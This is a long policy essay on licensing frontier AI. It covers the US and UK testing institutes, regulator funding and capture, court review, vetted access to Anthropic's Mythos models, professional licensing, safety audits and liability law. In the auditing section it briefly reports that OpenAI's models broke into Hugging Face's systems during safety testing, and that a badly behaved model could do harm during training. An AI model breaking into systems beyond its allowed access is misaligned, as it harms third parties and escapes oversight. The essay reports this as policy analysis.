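CAISI's troubles in 2026 were mostly political. In April the White House removed the centre's new director, Collin Burns, four days after he started. Burns had been a researcher at Anthropic, and Transformer attributes his removal partly to the administration's hostility to that company. Around the same time, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick invited two White House officials, Michael Kratsios and Sean Cairncross, to help run the centre, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). In May the Commerce Department deleted a section of its website about CAISI's testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI without explaining why.

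In June, Trump's executive order gave the NSA the main role in judging frontier models, and the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments. CAISI apparently tested Claude Fable a few days before the government forced the model offline, but Transformer reports that the results had little influence. The president's advisers, cabinet members and several business leaders fought over the decision instead.

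Politicians from both parties objected to the secrecy. On 26 June Ted Budd, a Republican senator, wrote to the White House asking it to let CAISI publish its research where possible (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). He pointed out that its reports on the Chinese developer DeepSeek had helped American companies avoid unsafe models. In August the Democratic congressman Ro Khanna (2026) complained that CAISI's latest evaluations of Chinese models had left out propaganda and censorship.

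Burns's replacement, Chris Fall, resigned after a few months. The head of CAISI's parent institute is now CAISI's acting director. In October Reuters relayed a report that the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, where they would answer to Kratsios and Cairncross. A White House official blamed poor coordination with the Commerce Department. In November two former government officials told the Associated Press that CAISI's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

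Critics of this arrangement fear that the White House could alter or bury findings the industry dislikes. Nobody has produced an example, though outsiders would struggle to find one while CAISI's reports stay secret. Others hope the arrangement will bring CAISI more money and attention. That hope is reasonable, since its tests seem to have had little influence when it was a small office inside the Commerce Department. AISI is also close to political power, and its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, advises the prime minister on AI. But AISI publishes much of its work, so a minister who wanted to change a result would be more likely to get caught.

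Congress could give CAISI more protection. A House bill, the AI Security and Innovation Act, would write the centre's duties into law and raise its funding to $20 million, the most House rules allowed the sponsors to offer. The draft Great American AI Act would authorise $100 million. A legal mandate would make CAISI harder to abolish, but the president could still replace its director.

### What the British institute cannot demand

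Besides its test results, the AI Security Institute (AISI) publishes Inspect, a free tool that other governments and independent testers use to run evaluations. AISI also compares open-weight models with the best closed ones, and reports on its website that two recent Chinese open-weight models were about as good at hacking as closed models released four to seven months earlier. According to Transformer, OpenAI's report on GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's report on Mythos and Fable both list vulnerabilities that AISI found but none from CAISI. This is only weak evidence of CAISI's ability, because companies decide what to include in these reports.

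AISI can also deliver unwelcome news. The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reports that AISI wrote to Prime Minister Andy Burnham on 29 November that existing safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work for more powerful systems. Burnham read parts of the letter to a parliamentary committee and published it the next day.

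But AISI has no legal right to see a model. In June a minister told the House of Lords that AISI was one of only a handful of organisations with access to Mythos and Fable before release (Hansard, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Three months later the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from AISI until American agencies had reviewed them. An official said this was "because they're American companies" (Stan, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, 2026). The White House also wanted to secure American systems before sharing the models with partners, according to Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026).

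The White House withdrew the request after 17 days, and AISI was testing GPT-6.2 Astra before its release a month later. But Kelly (2026) notes in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that the interruption was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model. A British licensing law could make access a condition of selling a model in Britain. It would do less about a model that an American developer uses only in the United States, and developers might launch late in Britain or not at all.

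AISI is also part of a ministry, so it has no more legal independence than CAISI. In 2024 the British government planned to make it a separate body, but it remains a directorate of DSIT. Ministers have also been seeking help from the companies that AISI tests. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced an extra £120 million for AISI in October, along with a new government biosecurity laboratory that will receive up to £200 million in free model use from OpenAI and Anthropic. The laboratory is separate from AISI, and there is no sign that the gift has influenced any test. But a minister who had to approve refusing a licence to either company would know that it was also a donor.

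### Hiring people who could earn more elsewhere

AI companies have advertised research jobs with salaries above $300,000, plus shares. AISI cannot match this, but it tops up civil service pay with an allowance for technical skills. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, conclude that AISI has brought top technical people into government despite the lower pay. Early access to powerful models is probably part of the attraction. But AISI has needed only about a hundred such people, and many of them presumably care about AI safety. A much larger agency might run out of willing candidates.

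American agencies can sometimes pay more too. A 2016 law lets the FDA pay some scientists up to $400,000 a year, the president's salary. Higher pay helps with recruitment but does not protect staff from political decisions, as the FDA's staff losses in 2025 showed.

Many of the best candidates will come from the companies they would regulate. CAISI's head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, used to lead OpenAI's research on alignment, or making models behave as intended. Such people know how developers run tests and where they might hide a weak result, but they may still hold their former colleagues' assumptions or own shares in the company. Selling the shares solves only the financial part of the problem. Burns's time at Anthropic made him unacceptable to a White House that disliked the company, though it did not obviously make him too friendly to the industry.

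Officials may also want to join the companies later. A 2016 study in the BMJ found that 15 of 26 cancer drug reviewers who had left the FDA later worked or consulted for the drug industry, though this does not show that they were lenient while at the agency. The economists Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann found better evidence of favouritism among American patent examiners, who granted more patents to the law firms that later hired them. But a 2015 study of Securities and Exchange Commission lawyers found that those who later joined private law firms had generally been tougher enforcers, perhaps because being tough showed employers their skill. A waiting period before officials can join a company they have reviewed seems sensible, but a long one would deter recruits who expect to return to industry.

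Governments can also borrow experts. An American law lets agencies temporarily take staff from universities and non-profit organisations, though generally not from companies. The Federation of American Scientists similarly proposes using government-funded research centres, which can pay more than the civil service. Federal officials would still make the final decision, so they would need enough expertise of their own to disagree with the assessors.

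AI could make reviewers faster. In 2025 the FDA introduced Elsa, an assistant built on Anthropic's Claude, and agency leaders said it saved a lot of time. Some employees told CNN that Elsa had invented studies. Models have improved a great deal since then, and they could already help an official search a long safety case for contradictions, though the official would still have to check the results. If an agency used Claude to assess an application from Anthropic or OpenAI, the losing side could object that the tool was made by the applicant or its competitor.

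### Reputation and capture

In his 2010 history of the FDA, *Reputation and Power*, Carpenter argues that an agency's power comes largely from its reputation. The law gives the FDA a veto, but the veto only works if others believe the agency uses it competently. When they do, judges are reluctant to overrule the agency, doctors trust what it approves, politicians hesitate to attack it, and drug companies follow even its informal advice.

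The theory also explains why such an agency might resist industry. If the FDA approves a drug that kills people, the victims can be identified and the mistake is public, whereas the patients who would have benefited from a good drug it delayed are harder to identify. Officials who want to protect the agency's reputation therefore have a reason to be careful, even when a company is pressing them to hurry. Frances Kelsey's refusal to approve thalidomide made her famous and strengthened the agency for decades. The same incentive can make an agency too cautious, and Carpenter's theory does not imply that its decisions are best for patients.

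The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that regulation usually serves the industry being regulated. A company can gain or lose billions of dollars from one decision, so it hires lobbyists and experts, while each member of the public has a much smaller stake and rarely pays attention. The company also knows more about its product than anyone else, and it can offer officials jobs. On this view, a licence is especially attractive to large companies because it keeps out competitors.

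The FDA's 2021 approval of the Alzheimer's drug Aduhelm is a strong example for the critics. None of the agency's 11 outside advisers had voted that the main evidence showed the drug worked. A congressional investigation later found that FDA staff had collaborated unusually closely with the manufacturer, Biogen. But patients' groups had also campaigned for approval, so industry pressure was not the only explanation. The decision damaged the FDA's reputation, and Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, largely refused to pay for the drug.

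Capture is harder to identify from an agency's general record. Carpenter showed in a 2004 paper that an honest regulator may approve large companies' products sooner because it has more experience of those companies. A licensing agency that approved OpenAI's models faster than a start-up's would therefore not necessarily be captured. Outsiders would need to see the evidence behind each decision to tell whether it was.

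The reputation theory suggests that an AI agency should start publishing good work before it has to refuse anyone a licence. AISI is doing this. The AI Now Institute's *What can we learn from the FDA model for AI regulation?* similarly credits the FDA with organising a field of expertise and spreading knowledge well beyond its staff. CAISI had begun to earn a reputation for expertise with its reports on DeepSeek, but it can do little to build on that while its work is secret. Only the White House and the companies still see the work, and they are the two groups whose pressure a regulator most needs to withstand.

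### Who should pay for the regulator?

Licence fees would spare taxpayers the cost of the regulator and could grow with the number of applications. But the regulator could come to depend on its applicants. The AI Now Institute objects that the FDA has to account for its budget to the companies that pay its fees.

Before the financial crisis, the Office of Thrift Supervision, a US bank regulator, got 12–15% of its revenue from one bank, Washington Mutual. The bank could have escaped the agency's supervision by switching to a different kind of charter, so the agency had a reason to keep it happy. A Senate investigation found that the agency's examiners had identified more than 500 serious deficiencies at the bank in five years, but the agency did little to force improvements. The bank failed in September 2008, and Congress abolished the agency in 2010.

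A frontier AI regulator could depend even more on the companies it regulates. If the six companies that signed the White House accord shared its cost equally, each would provide about 17% of its money. Congress could reduce the danger by setting the budget itself and charging fees by a fixed formula. The NRC works roughly this way. It recovers nearly all its costs from the companies it regulates, but those companies, unlike drug companies, do not negotiate the terms with their regulator. They can still lobby Congress to cut the NRC's budget.

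### Would a refusal survive in court?

From 1984, American courts followed the *Chevron* doctrine, under which a judge had to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law. The Supreme Court ended this in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* in June 2024. Judges must now decide for themselves what a law means, although they can still learn from an agency's reasoning. At oral argument, Justice Elena Kagan, who later dissented, used a future AI law as an example. She thought Congress could not foresee how AI would develop and would want experts to fill the gaps.

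*Loper Bright* matters less for judgements of fact. Suppose a law requires a licence for any model that poses a "catastrophic risk". A judge would decide whether that phrase covers a hack that costs $500 million and kills nobody. The agency would decide whether its tests show that a particular model is likely to cause such a hack. A judge reviewing that finding would mainly ask whether the agency had considered the evidence and explained its reasoning sensibly. In a 1983 case about nuclear waste, the Supreme Court told judges to be especially deferential when an agency makes predictions at the frontiers of science, and *Loper Bright* did not overturn that case.

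Congress can also reduce the problem by explicitly giving an agency the job of defining a term, which *Loper Bright* allows. An agency would take a much greater risk if it claimed a licensing power under an old law about something else, because since 2022 the Supreme Court has required clear permission from Congress for decisions of great economic and political importance.

A case about e-cigarettes shows how a court might treat refusals. Companies need the FDA's permission to sell new tobacco products, and the FDA rejected flavoured e-cigarettes because the applicants had not shown that the benefits to adult smokers outweighed the risk to young people. Two applicants complained that the FDA had changed its evidence requirements after they applied. An appeals court agreed, but in April 2025 the Supreme Court unanimously rejected that complaint, finding the refusals consistent enough with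 the FDA's earlier guidance.

An AI agency could easily have more trouble with this kind of complaint. Its tests would go out of date within months, so it might have to judge a model by a standard that did not exist when the developer began training. It could warn applicants that the tests will change and publish the reasons for each change, but a classified threshold like the one in the June order makes that difficult. A judge can examine secret evidence in private, but a developer cannot effectively challenge a test result if it doesn't know what score would have been low enough.

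## Who would control use and check developers, as doctors and auditors do?

Even an excellent regulator could not vet every user of a dangerous model or watch every engineer who builds one. In other industries, professionals do much of this work. Doctors decide who may take a drug, civil engineers are personally responsible for the bridges they design, and outside accountants check a company's books.

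### Deciding who may use a dangerous model

In April 2026, Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gave only selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview so that they could repair their software before attackers had a comparable model. Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing* names 11 outside launch partners, including Apple, Google, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and mentions more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software.

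In June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries. Each had to meet the company's security requirements, and each maintained software that could cause a catastrophe if successfully attacked. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimates that, for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Choosing partners this way favours suppliers of widely used software, so a small hospital would mostly benefit indirectly, when its suppliers fixed their products. The first partners had already found more than 10,000 serious flaws.

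The White House also influenced who got access. It opposed an earlier plan to add about 70 companies over concerns about security and computing power, according to The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic's plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*. Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026) reports that Anthropic denied being short of computing power. The larger expansion in June followed several weeks of work with the government.

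By October, organisations could apply through a standard process with three tiers of access. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) requires applicants to prove their identity, describe their security work and confirm that they have certain protections. The company aims to reply within seven working days. It is more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers, and it reviews every new applicant for the top tier together with the US government. It can later narrow or withdraw access, and it normally keeps customers' data to look for misuse. Under *Trusted access for biology research*, OpenAI similarly asks biologists for proof of identity and employer, and for a research purpose that fits their institution's mission.

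Prescription rules also let a company sell one product on different terms to different people. Americans can buy 200 mg ibuprofen tablets off the shelf but need a prescription for 800 mg ones. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, the company similarly offers one underlying model as both Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2. Anyone can use Fable, whose safeguards block or limit risky work, while Mythos has looser safeguards and is only for vetted organisations. Since August, business customers have also been able to have Mythos scan their own code and suggest repairs, though they cannot give the model instructions directly.

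A doctor usually earns nothing from the sale of the drugs they prescribe, whereas Anthropic sells the model, writes the admission rules, applies them and monitors the customers. Each new customer brings in money, but a disaster could ruin its reputation. Several launch partners, including Amazon and Google, have invested in Anthropic, although they would have qualified under almost any sensible test. Google is also a competitor, so Anthropic has not simply used the scheme to shut out rivals. But its published rules mention no appeal to anyone outside the company, so a rejected applicant has little protection against an unfair decision.

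A doctor also makes a separate decision for each patient, mainly to protect that patient. Anthropic approves a whole organisation, whose staff can then use the model for thousands of tasks, and the people in danger are mostly outside it. This is closer to the registration that American laboratories need before handling the most dangerous pathogens, except that a company makes most of the decisions. The control is also imperfect. Fortune (2026) reported that a group of outsiders had gained access to Mythos Preview within weeks of its launch.

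Staged access to a model can give defenders a head start, but one company may not be able to keep a dangerous ability scarce for long. In June Anthropic expected many other companies to have models like Mythos Preview within 6 to 12 months, and warned that they might release them without adequate safeguards. Prescription rules work because every pharmacy has to follow them, whereas no American law makes Anthropic's competitors take the same precautions it does. A developer that publishes a model's weights also gives up control over who uses it.

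### Licensing an AI system like a doctor

Hospitals already have people who could control how a model is used. In November 2025, Eric Bressman and three co-authors proposed in *JAMA Internal Medicine* that regulators license medical AI much as they license doctors. According to a summary by Penn LDI, a health policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, they think the FDA's process for medical software works best for a product with one manufacturer and a narrow task, such as identifying dangerous spots on a lung scan. A more general assistant may combine one company's model with another's fine-tuning and a third's plug-ins, making it unclear who is responsible for the result.

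Under the proposal, an AI system would first pass tests of particular skills and then work under supervision in selected hospitals, like a newly qualified doctor. Its licence would specify which tasks it could do, for which patients and with how much independence. Each hospital would decide which of these tasks to allow and could switch the system off if its results got worse. The system would take updated tests every year, and a licensing board could suspend or revoke its licence. The supervising doctor and the hospital would be liable for riskier tasks, while the developer would be liable where the system worked more independently.

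The proposal has the advantage that hospitals already decide which procedures each surgeon may perform. They can also see what happens to their patients, which a model developer usually cannot.

The examination is less convincing, because a person who passes a hard medical exam can usually also do simpler clinical work, but a model that passes may not be able to. *AI's Hippocratic Oath* (Sharma, 2025) cites research in which AI did very well on medical students' exams but failed to write accurate and useful notes from patients' records. Current models are far better, but regulators would still need to test each task separately. Yearly tests may also be too infrequent for a product that its developer updates every few months, so the hospitals' own monitoring would be important.

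This kind of licence could work for other uses that already have a responsible professional, such as legal advice. It would do little about people who ask a general chatbot for medical advice at home, and nothing to stop a hacker.

### Making engineers answer for their work

Chinmayi Sharma, a law professor at Fordham University, wants to license the people who build AI. She opens with the hundreds of AI tools that developers built in 2020 to help hospitals deal with COVID-19. One review she cites found that none of 62 models for reading chest scans was fit for use on patients, though hospitals had already begun using such tools. Sharma blames basic engineering errors, such as using poor data, and the decision to sell unfinished products to desperate hospitals.

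Under Sharma's proposal, engineers would need a licence to build commercial AI products. To get one, they would complete standard training and demonstrate competence. They would then have to follow technical and ethical rules written by their own profession, and could lose their licence for serious failures. Sharma expects this to give engineers more power over their employers. An engineer could refuse a manager's demand for a rushed release because obeying might be malpractice, and the manager could not lawfully give the job to someone without a licence.

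In an ordinary negligence case, the jury decides whether the defendant took reasonable care, whereas in a typical malpractice case it compares the defendant's conduct with what competent members of the profession customarily do, usually with the help of expert witnesses. This protects a surgeon whose patient dies despite proper treatment.

Bryan Choi, another law professor, explored in *Software as a Profession* (2020) whether courts should treat software engineers as professionals in this sense. According to Sharma, Choi stopped short of recommending licences. In *AI Malpractice* (2024), Choi was also sceptical of a professional standard for AI engineers, because their field is new and has no agreed way of doing the work. Sharma replies that this is why AI engineering needs a profession, which would push its members to develop standards.

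The history of medicine partly supports her view, since American states licensed doctors long before randomised trials existed. But licensing did not stop some doctors from prescribing the untested elixir of 1937. AI engineers could probably agree now on rules for protecting a model's weights or keeping test questions out of its training data. However, they do not know how to ensure that a much more capable model will behave as intended, so an examiner could not test them on the correct method.

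Software engineers have also shown little interest in licences. The Association for Computing Machinery, the leading society of computer scientists, opposed licensing software engineers in 1999 because it thought the field was not ready. American engineering boards introduced a licensing exam in software engineering in 2013 and dropped it in 2019, after only 81 people had taken it. But most software engineers did not need the licence to work, so the low uptake is weak evidence about what would happen if a licence were compulsory.

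The way developers divide the work is a more serious problem. An engineer who approves the drawings for a bridge can review the whole design, but hundreds of people may contribute to a frontier model, and its dangerous abilities may result from a combination of data, computing power and tools that none of them chose alone. Even in older branches of engineering, most American states exempt manufacturers' employees from licensing, so many engineers who design cars and aircraft have no personal licence.

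A law could instead make one senior person responsible for each release. After the accounting scandals of the early 2000s, Congress required the chief executives and finance chiefs of listed companies to certify their accounts personally. A similar rule could require an AI executive to sign the safety case and penalize them for any statement they knew was false. Courts would not have to work out which of several hundred employees had caused the problem, and the executive would have a strong reason to listen to people who raised concerns.

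Licensing can also protect established workers from competition. A 2015 White House review found that most research did not show that stricter occupational licensing improved quality or safety, while prices usually rose. Sharma recognises the danger but argues that licences are justified when customers cannot judge expert work and bad work can harm the wider public. Both conditions apply to AI. But the people best qualified to write the rules would mostly work for a few large developers. They might honestly believe that only their employers' expensive methods were safe, and write rules that made it very hard for a university or a small company to build a model.

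### What a safety auditor does

External auditors can check a developer even if its staff are not licensed. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes an audit as a process in which outsiders rigorously check a developer's safety and security claims, as well as its systems and practices. An evaluator might test only what a model can do, while an auditor also investigates whether the company does what it has promised.

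Suppose a developer claims that its safeguards stop the public from using its model to write working attack code. An audit that followed their principles might go like this:

1. The auditor and the developer agree which claims and models the audit covers, what standard applies and how certain the conclusions need to be.
2. The auditor collects evidence, including unpublished test results, details of the model's training and records of safety decisions. It also interviews staff.
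3. It repeats some of the company's tests and attacks the safeguards with methods of its own.
4. It checks the rest of the organisation. Employees may have a version of the model without safeguards, for example, or a thief may be able to copy the weights.
5. The developer can correct factual errors in the draft report but cannot dictate its conclusions.
6. The auditor gives the full report to the company's board, and in some cases to a regulator, and publishes a shorter version without sensitive details.

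The report should also state when its conclusions would stop being valid. An update to the model or its software could make them misleading within days or weeks, so Brundage and colleagues want automatic monitoring and new reviews after major changes, as well as periodic audits.

They divide audits into four levels of assurance. The lowest, AAL-1, is the best current practice and still relies heavily on what the company tells the auditor. At AAL-2, which they recommend as the next goal for the leading developers, the auditor sees more private information and examines the whole company. The two highest levels are not yet feasible. The top one would let an auditor rule out serious deception by the company.

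Outside testers often get much less access than this. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that some now have days instead of weeks to study a model before its release. They may also share a single connection with other testers and quickly reach its usage limit. Companies provide this access voluntarily, so testers "have to stay on their good side", as former evaluator Lawrence Chan put it. Europe's voluntary code of practice asks developers of the riskiest models to give external evaluators free access, according to Fortune (2026).

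An audit just before release may also be too late. In July 2026, during safety testing, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing organisation Apollo Research, argues that a badly behaved model could do harm during training or internal tests. That is a reason for auditors to check a developer's security and internal use of its models regularly, even when no release is planned.

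### Who should pay the auditor?

A company usually pays its own auditor and can hire another the next year if it dislikes the result. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned $52 million from the energy company Enron in 2000, more than half of it for work other than auditing. Andersen approved accounts that hid huge debts, and Enron went bankrupt in December 2001. Congress responded in 2002 by banning auditors from selling many other services to the companies they audit and creating the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board to inspect auditors.

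Companies still choose and pay their auditors, and audit quality is uneven. In 46% of the audits it inspected in 2023, the board found that the auditor had not gathered enough evidence to support its opinion. The board concentrates on riskier audits, so the figure for all audits is probably lower.

Credit rating agencies offer a worse precedent. They judge how likely a borrower is to repay, and since the 1970s the borrowers have mostly paid them. The official inquiry into the financial crisis found that Moody's later downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it had given its top rating in 2006. Bad models and an unexpected fall in house prices explain part of this, but charging borrowers also appears to lead to higher ratings. Researchers compared ratings from the years when Moody's already charged borrowers and its rival Standard & Poor's still charged investors. Standard & Poor's gave lower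 ratings on average until 1974, when it also began charging borrowers and the gap disappeared.

Changing how auditors get work can make them more honest. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories used to choose and pay the firms that measured their pollution. The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan ran an experiment that instead assigned some factories an auditor at random and paid the auditor a fixed fee from a central fund. Other inspectors repeated some of the measurements. The randomly assigned auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories then polluted less. The experiment changed several things at once, so it does not show whether the payment, the random assignment or the repeat checks mattered most.

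The pressure on AI auditors could be especially strong because there are few frontier developers. An auditor with three clients could lose a third of its income by offending one. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose their financial ties and wait before moving to or from a developer. They also recommend a body like the accounting board, with the power to withdraw an auditor's accreditation, and urgent research into other ways to pay auditors. The Gujarat scheme seems a good place to start. Developers could all contribute to a fund, and a regulator could assign the auditors. Random assignment would be harder with so few qualified firms, but the regulator could at least stop developers from choosing their own auditors.

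### How many organisations could do it?

There is no official register of qualified AI safety auditors. At a rough estimate, a dozen specialist groups can test a frontier model for dangerous abilities or attack its safeguards. If AAL-1 was the best current practice in January 2026, no organisation had yet completed the deeper AAL-2 audit that Brundage and colleagues recommend for leading developers.

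Some of the best-known organisations do not consider themselves auditors. METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, wrote in *Clarifying METR's auditing role* that its early work on GPT-4 and Claude did not count as auditing, because it lacked the necessary access and, under confidentiality agreements, had no right to tell outsiders what it found. Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, founded the institute AVERI to promote auditing, but his *The Launch of AVERI* says that it mainly does research and plans only pilot audits. Apollo Research, by contrast, describes itself as an external auditor in *Theories of Change for AI Auditing*, and argues that auditors' recommendations need a regulator's authority behind them.

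Large accounting firms could supply many more people. Their staff know how to examine records and interview managers, but the firms would need to hire or borrow specialists to test the models. The six companies in the White House accord are each due to hire an auditor by 31 December, so demand is growing even though there is no agreement yet on who is qualified.

### The Illinois audit

Illinois will be the first American state to require independent audits of large frontier developers. The audits will be yearly, starting in 2028. The state House passed the bill, SB 315, by 110 votes to none and the Senate by 52 to 5, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*, and the governor signed it on 6 July 2026.

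The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires an auditor with access to experts in frontier model safety. The auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's fee may not depend on the audit's result. The developer must provide all the material the auditor reasonably needs, though it can require the auditor to read sensitive documents on the developer's premises. The lead auditor must sign the report. These protections are sensible, but the developer still chooses the auditor and pays for the audit.

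The audit mainly checks whether the company has followed its own safety framework and published the required reports. Each developer sets its own danger thresholds, so one with a weak framework could pass by following it. The law also refers to "generally accepted auditing standards", which exist for company accounts but not yet for the safety of frontier models. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) points out that the law does not define the "internal controls" that the auditor must assess.

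State officials may not see everything the auditor finds. The developer can remove trade secrets and security details before it sends them the report, and DLA Piper notes that the law gives no state body an explicit right to the full version. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) reports that the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Even the larger fine is less than 0.6% of a year's revenue for any company the law covers. A bad audit does not stop a release, but it could embarrass the developer and give the attorney general evidence for a case.

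Other proposals would give the government more control over the auditors. The draft Great American AI Act would create a federal licence for "independent verification organisations", private bodies that large developers would hire to audit them. Virginia has ordered a study of a similar system. Some versions also offer certified developers legal protection, which would give them another reason to want a lenient auditor. A government licence would help keep out incompetent auditors if officials could recognise a bad audit.

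### Which job is closest to being filled?

Control over who may use a dangerous model is the most developed part of licensing, because Anthropic and OpenAI already vet customers and the US government reviews some of those customers. A licensing law could build on this by making access rules a condition of release and letting rejected applicants appeal to someone other than the seller. These provisions would matter most for abilities such as hacking, which defenders need as well as attackers.

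Auditing is further behind in practice, since few people have the skills and nobody has tested the Illinois system. But it has a better chance of becoming independent of the developers, because a law already requires it and other industries have tried several ways to manage the conflict of interest that arises when companies pay their own auditors. A licensed profession of AI engineers is much more distant, but regulators could start without one if they had good auditors and an executive who was personally responsible for each release.

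## Would liability law support licensing?

Suppose criminals use a licensed model to shut down a hospital's computers, a patient dies because her doctors cannot see her scans, and her family sues the developer. Lawsuits like this could support licensing in two ways. The threat of damages gives a developer a reason to do more than its licence requires, and the documents it has to produce in court may reveal a danger that the regulator missed. But the family can collect damages only if it proves its case and the developer has enough money to pay.

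### What the family would have to prove

American tort law is mostly state law, and the most common claim is negligence. The family would have to show that the developer owed the patient a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and so caused her death. Some judges decide what is reasonable by comparing the cost of a precaution with the harm it could be expected to prevent. Under that test, a developer was negligent if it could have prevented $10 million of expected harm by spending $1 million and didn't.

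The family would need evidence of what a careful developer does, but the field has few agreed methods. In May 2025 a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI against Mark Walters, a radio host whom ChatGPT had falsely accused of embezzlement. One of the judge's reasons was that Walters had offered no evidence of what a reasonable company in OpenAI's position would have done differently.

Causation may be even harder to prove, because the family has to show that the attack would probably have failed without the model, and the best evidence is likely to be in the developer's records. If the criminals ran an open-weight model on their own computers, there may be no records at all. The developer can also argue that it isn't responsible for somebody else's crime, and courts often accept this argument unless the crime was foreseeable. The hospital might recover nothing for lost income, because negligence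 law generally does not compensate strangers for purely financial losses.

Product liability depends more on the product than on the company's conduct. A claimant can argue that one unit was made incorrectly, that the design was too dangerous, or that the warnings were inadequate. As the policy researcher Dean Ball recounts in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), American scholars and judges expanded this kind of liability in the mid-20th century to make companies pay for the injuries they caused. By the 1980s, makers of vaccines and aircraft were struggling to get insurance, and many states then limited damages.

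A company can be liable for a faulty unit however careful it was. But when the design itself is dangerous, courts in most states ask whether a reasonable safer alternative existed, which is close to asking whether the company was negligent. A family suing an AI developer might point to a safeguard that a rival used and the developer left out.

Courts also impose strict liability, which requires neither carelessness nor a defect, for a few abnormally dangerous activities such as blasting with explosives. Releasing a frontier model is unlikely to qualify under current law, partly because courts usually reserve the category for uncommon activities, and more than a billion people use AI.

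### American lawsuits so far

The most important ruling on whether AI is a product came in a lawsuit over the death of Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida who had become attached to a chatbot on Character.AI. In May 2025 a federal judge let his mother's claims go ahead. The judge treated the app as a product for claims about its design, such as its lack of age checks, but not for claims about the ideas its characters expressed. UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product* counts the case among the first in which courts have begun to apply product liability to AI. Character.AI and its backer Google agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeals court reviewed the point.

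In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had discussed suicide with ChatGPT, sued OpenAI for defective design, failure to warn and negligence. Other families have since filed similar claims. Each case involves one identifiable user and a saved conversation, so it is much easier to prove than a case about a hacked hospital.

Companies have already agreed or been ordered to pay large sums in neighbouring areas of law. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion because it had downloaded pirated copies of their books. The same year a Miami jury ordered Tesla to pay about $243 million over a fatal crash involving its driver-assistance software, even though the driver had been reaching for his phone. The jury assigned Tesla a third of the blame, and most of the sum was punitive damages, which are meant to punish the defendant.

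*September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Florida is trying to bar OpenAI from developing new models without independent safety guardrails. If a judge agreed, the result would be closer to licensing, but a court with no testing staff would set the conditions for OpenAI's work on new models.

### When the regulator has already approved the product

In medicine, courts and regulators have had decades to work out how lawsuits and approval fit together. Under the learned intermediary doctrine, a drug company can usually meet its duty to warn patients by warning their doctors. The regulator approves the warning, the doctor applies it to the patient, and a court can later decide whether the warning was good enough.

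According to PYMNTS's *Healthcare AI Rules Shift Risk From Regulators to Hospitals*, when medical AI changes after sale, doctors may not understand how it reached a recommendation, and nobody may be able to reconstruct which version was running when a mistake occurred. A company that builds a product on a general-purpose model has the same difficulty. Warnings also don't protect anyone when the user is a hacker.

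In April 2000, Diana Levine, a professional musician, went to a Vermont clinic with a migraine. A physician assistant tried to inject the anti-nausea drug Phenergan into a vein, but it entered an artery and caused gangrene, and surgeons amputated her forearm. The label warned about the drug entering an artery but did not specifically warn against injecting it directly into a vein, although a drip would have been far safer. Levine settled with the clinic and then sued the manufacturer, Wyeth. A jury put her damages at $7.4 million.

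Wyeth replied that the FDA had approved the label. In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), the US Supreme Court ruled six to three that this was not a complete defence. FDA rules let a company strengthen a warning first and ask for approval afterwards, and there was no evidence that the agency would have refused. The company remained responsible for its label. The trial court had found records of at least 20 similar amputations since the 1960s, and concluded that the FDA had given the question no more than passing attention.

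The ruling's reach is limited because the court decided in 2011 that patients generally cannot bring such claims against makers of generic drugs, which account for about nine in ten American prescriptions. Generic makers must copy the brand-name label and cannot strengthen it on their own.

The rule is different for medical devices. In 1996 a balloon catheter burst inside Charles Riegel's artery after his doctor inflated it beyond the pressure on the label. In 2008 the Supreme Court ruled eight to one that he could not sue the manufacturer, Medtronic, over a design and label that the FDA had fully approved. The Congressional Research Service's *Riegel v. Medtronic, Inc* explains that Congress had written preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law, into its 1976 law on devices. Congress wrote no such clause for prescription drugs. Patients can still sue a device maker for breaking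 FDA rules.

This protection depends on how thoroughly the FDA has reviewed the device. Most new devices in the riskiest class reach the market without full approval because they are similar to an existing device, and patients injured by them can generally still sue.

### Do lawsuits help the regulator?

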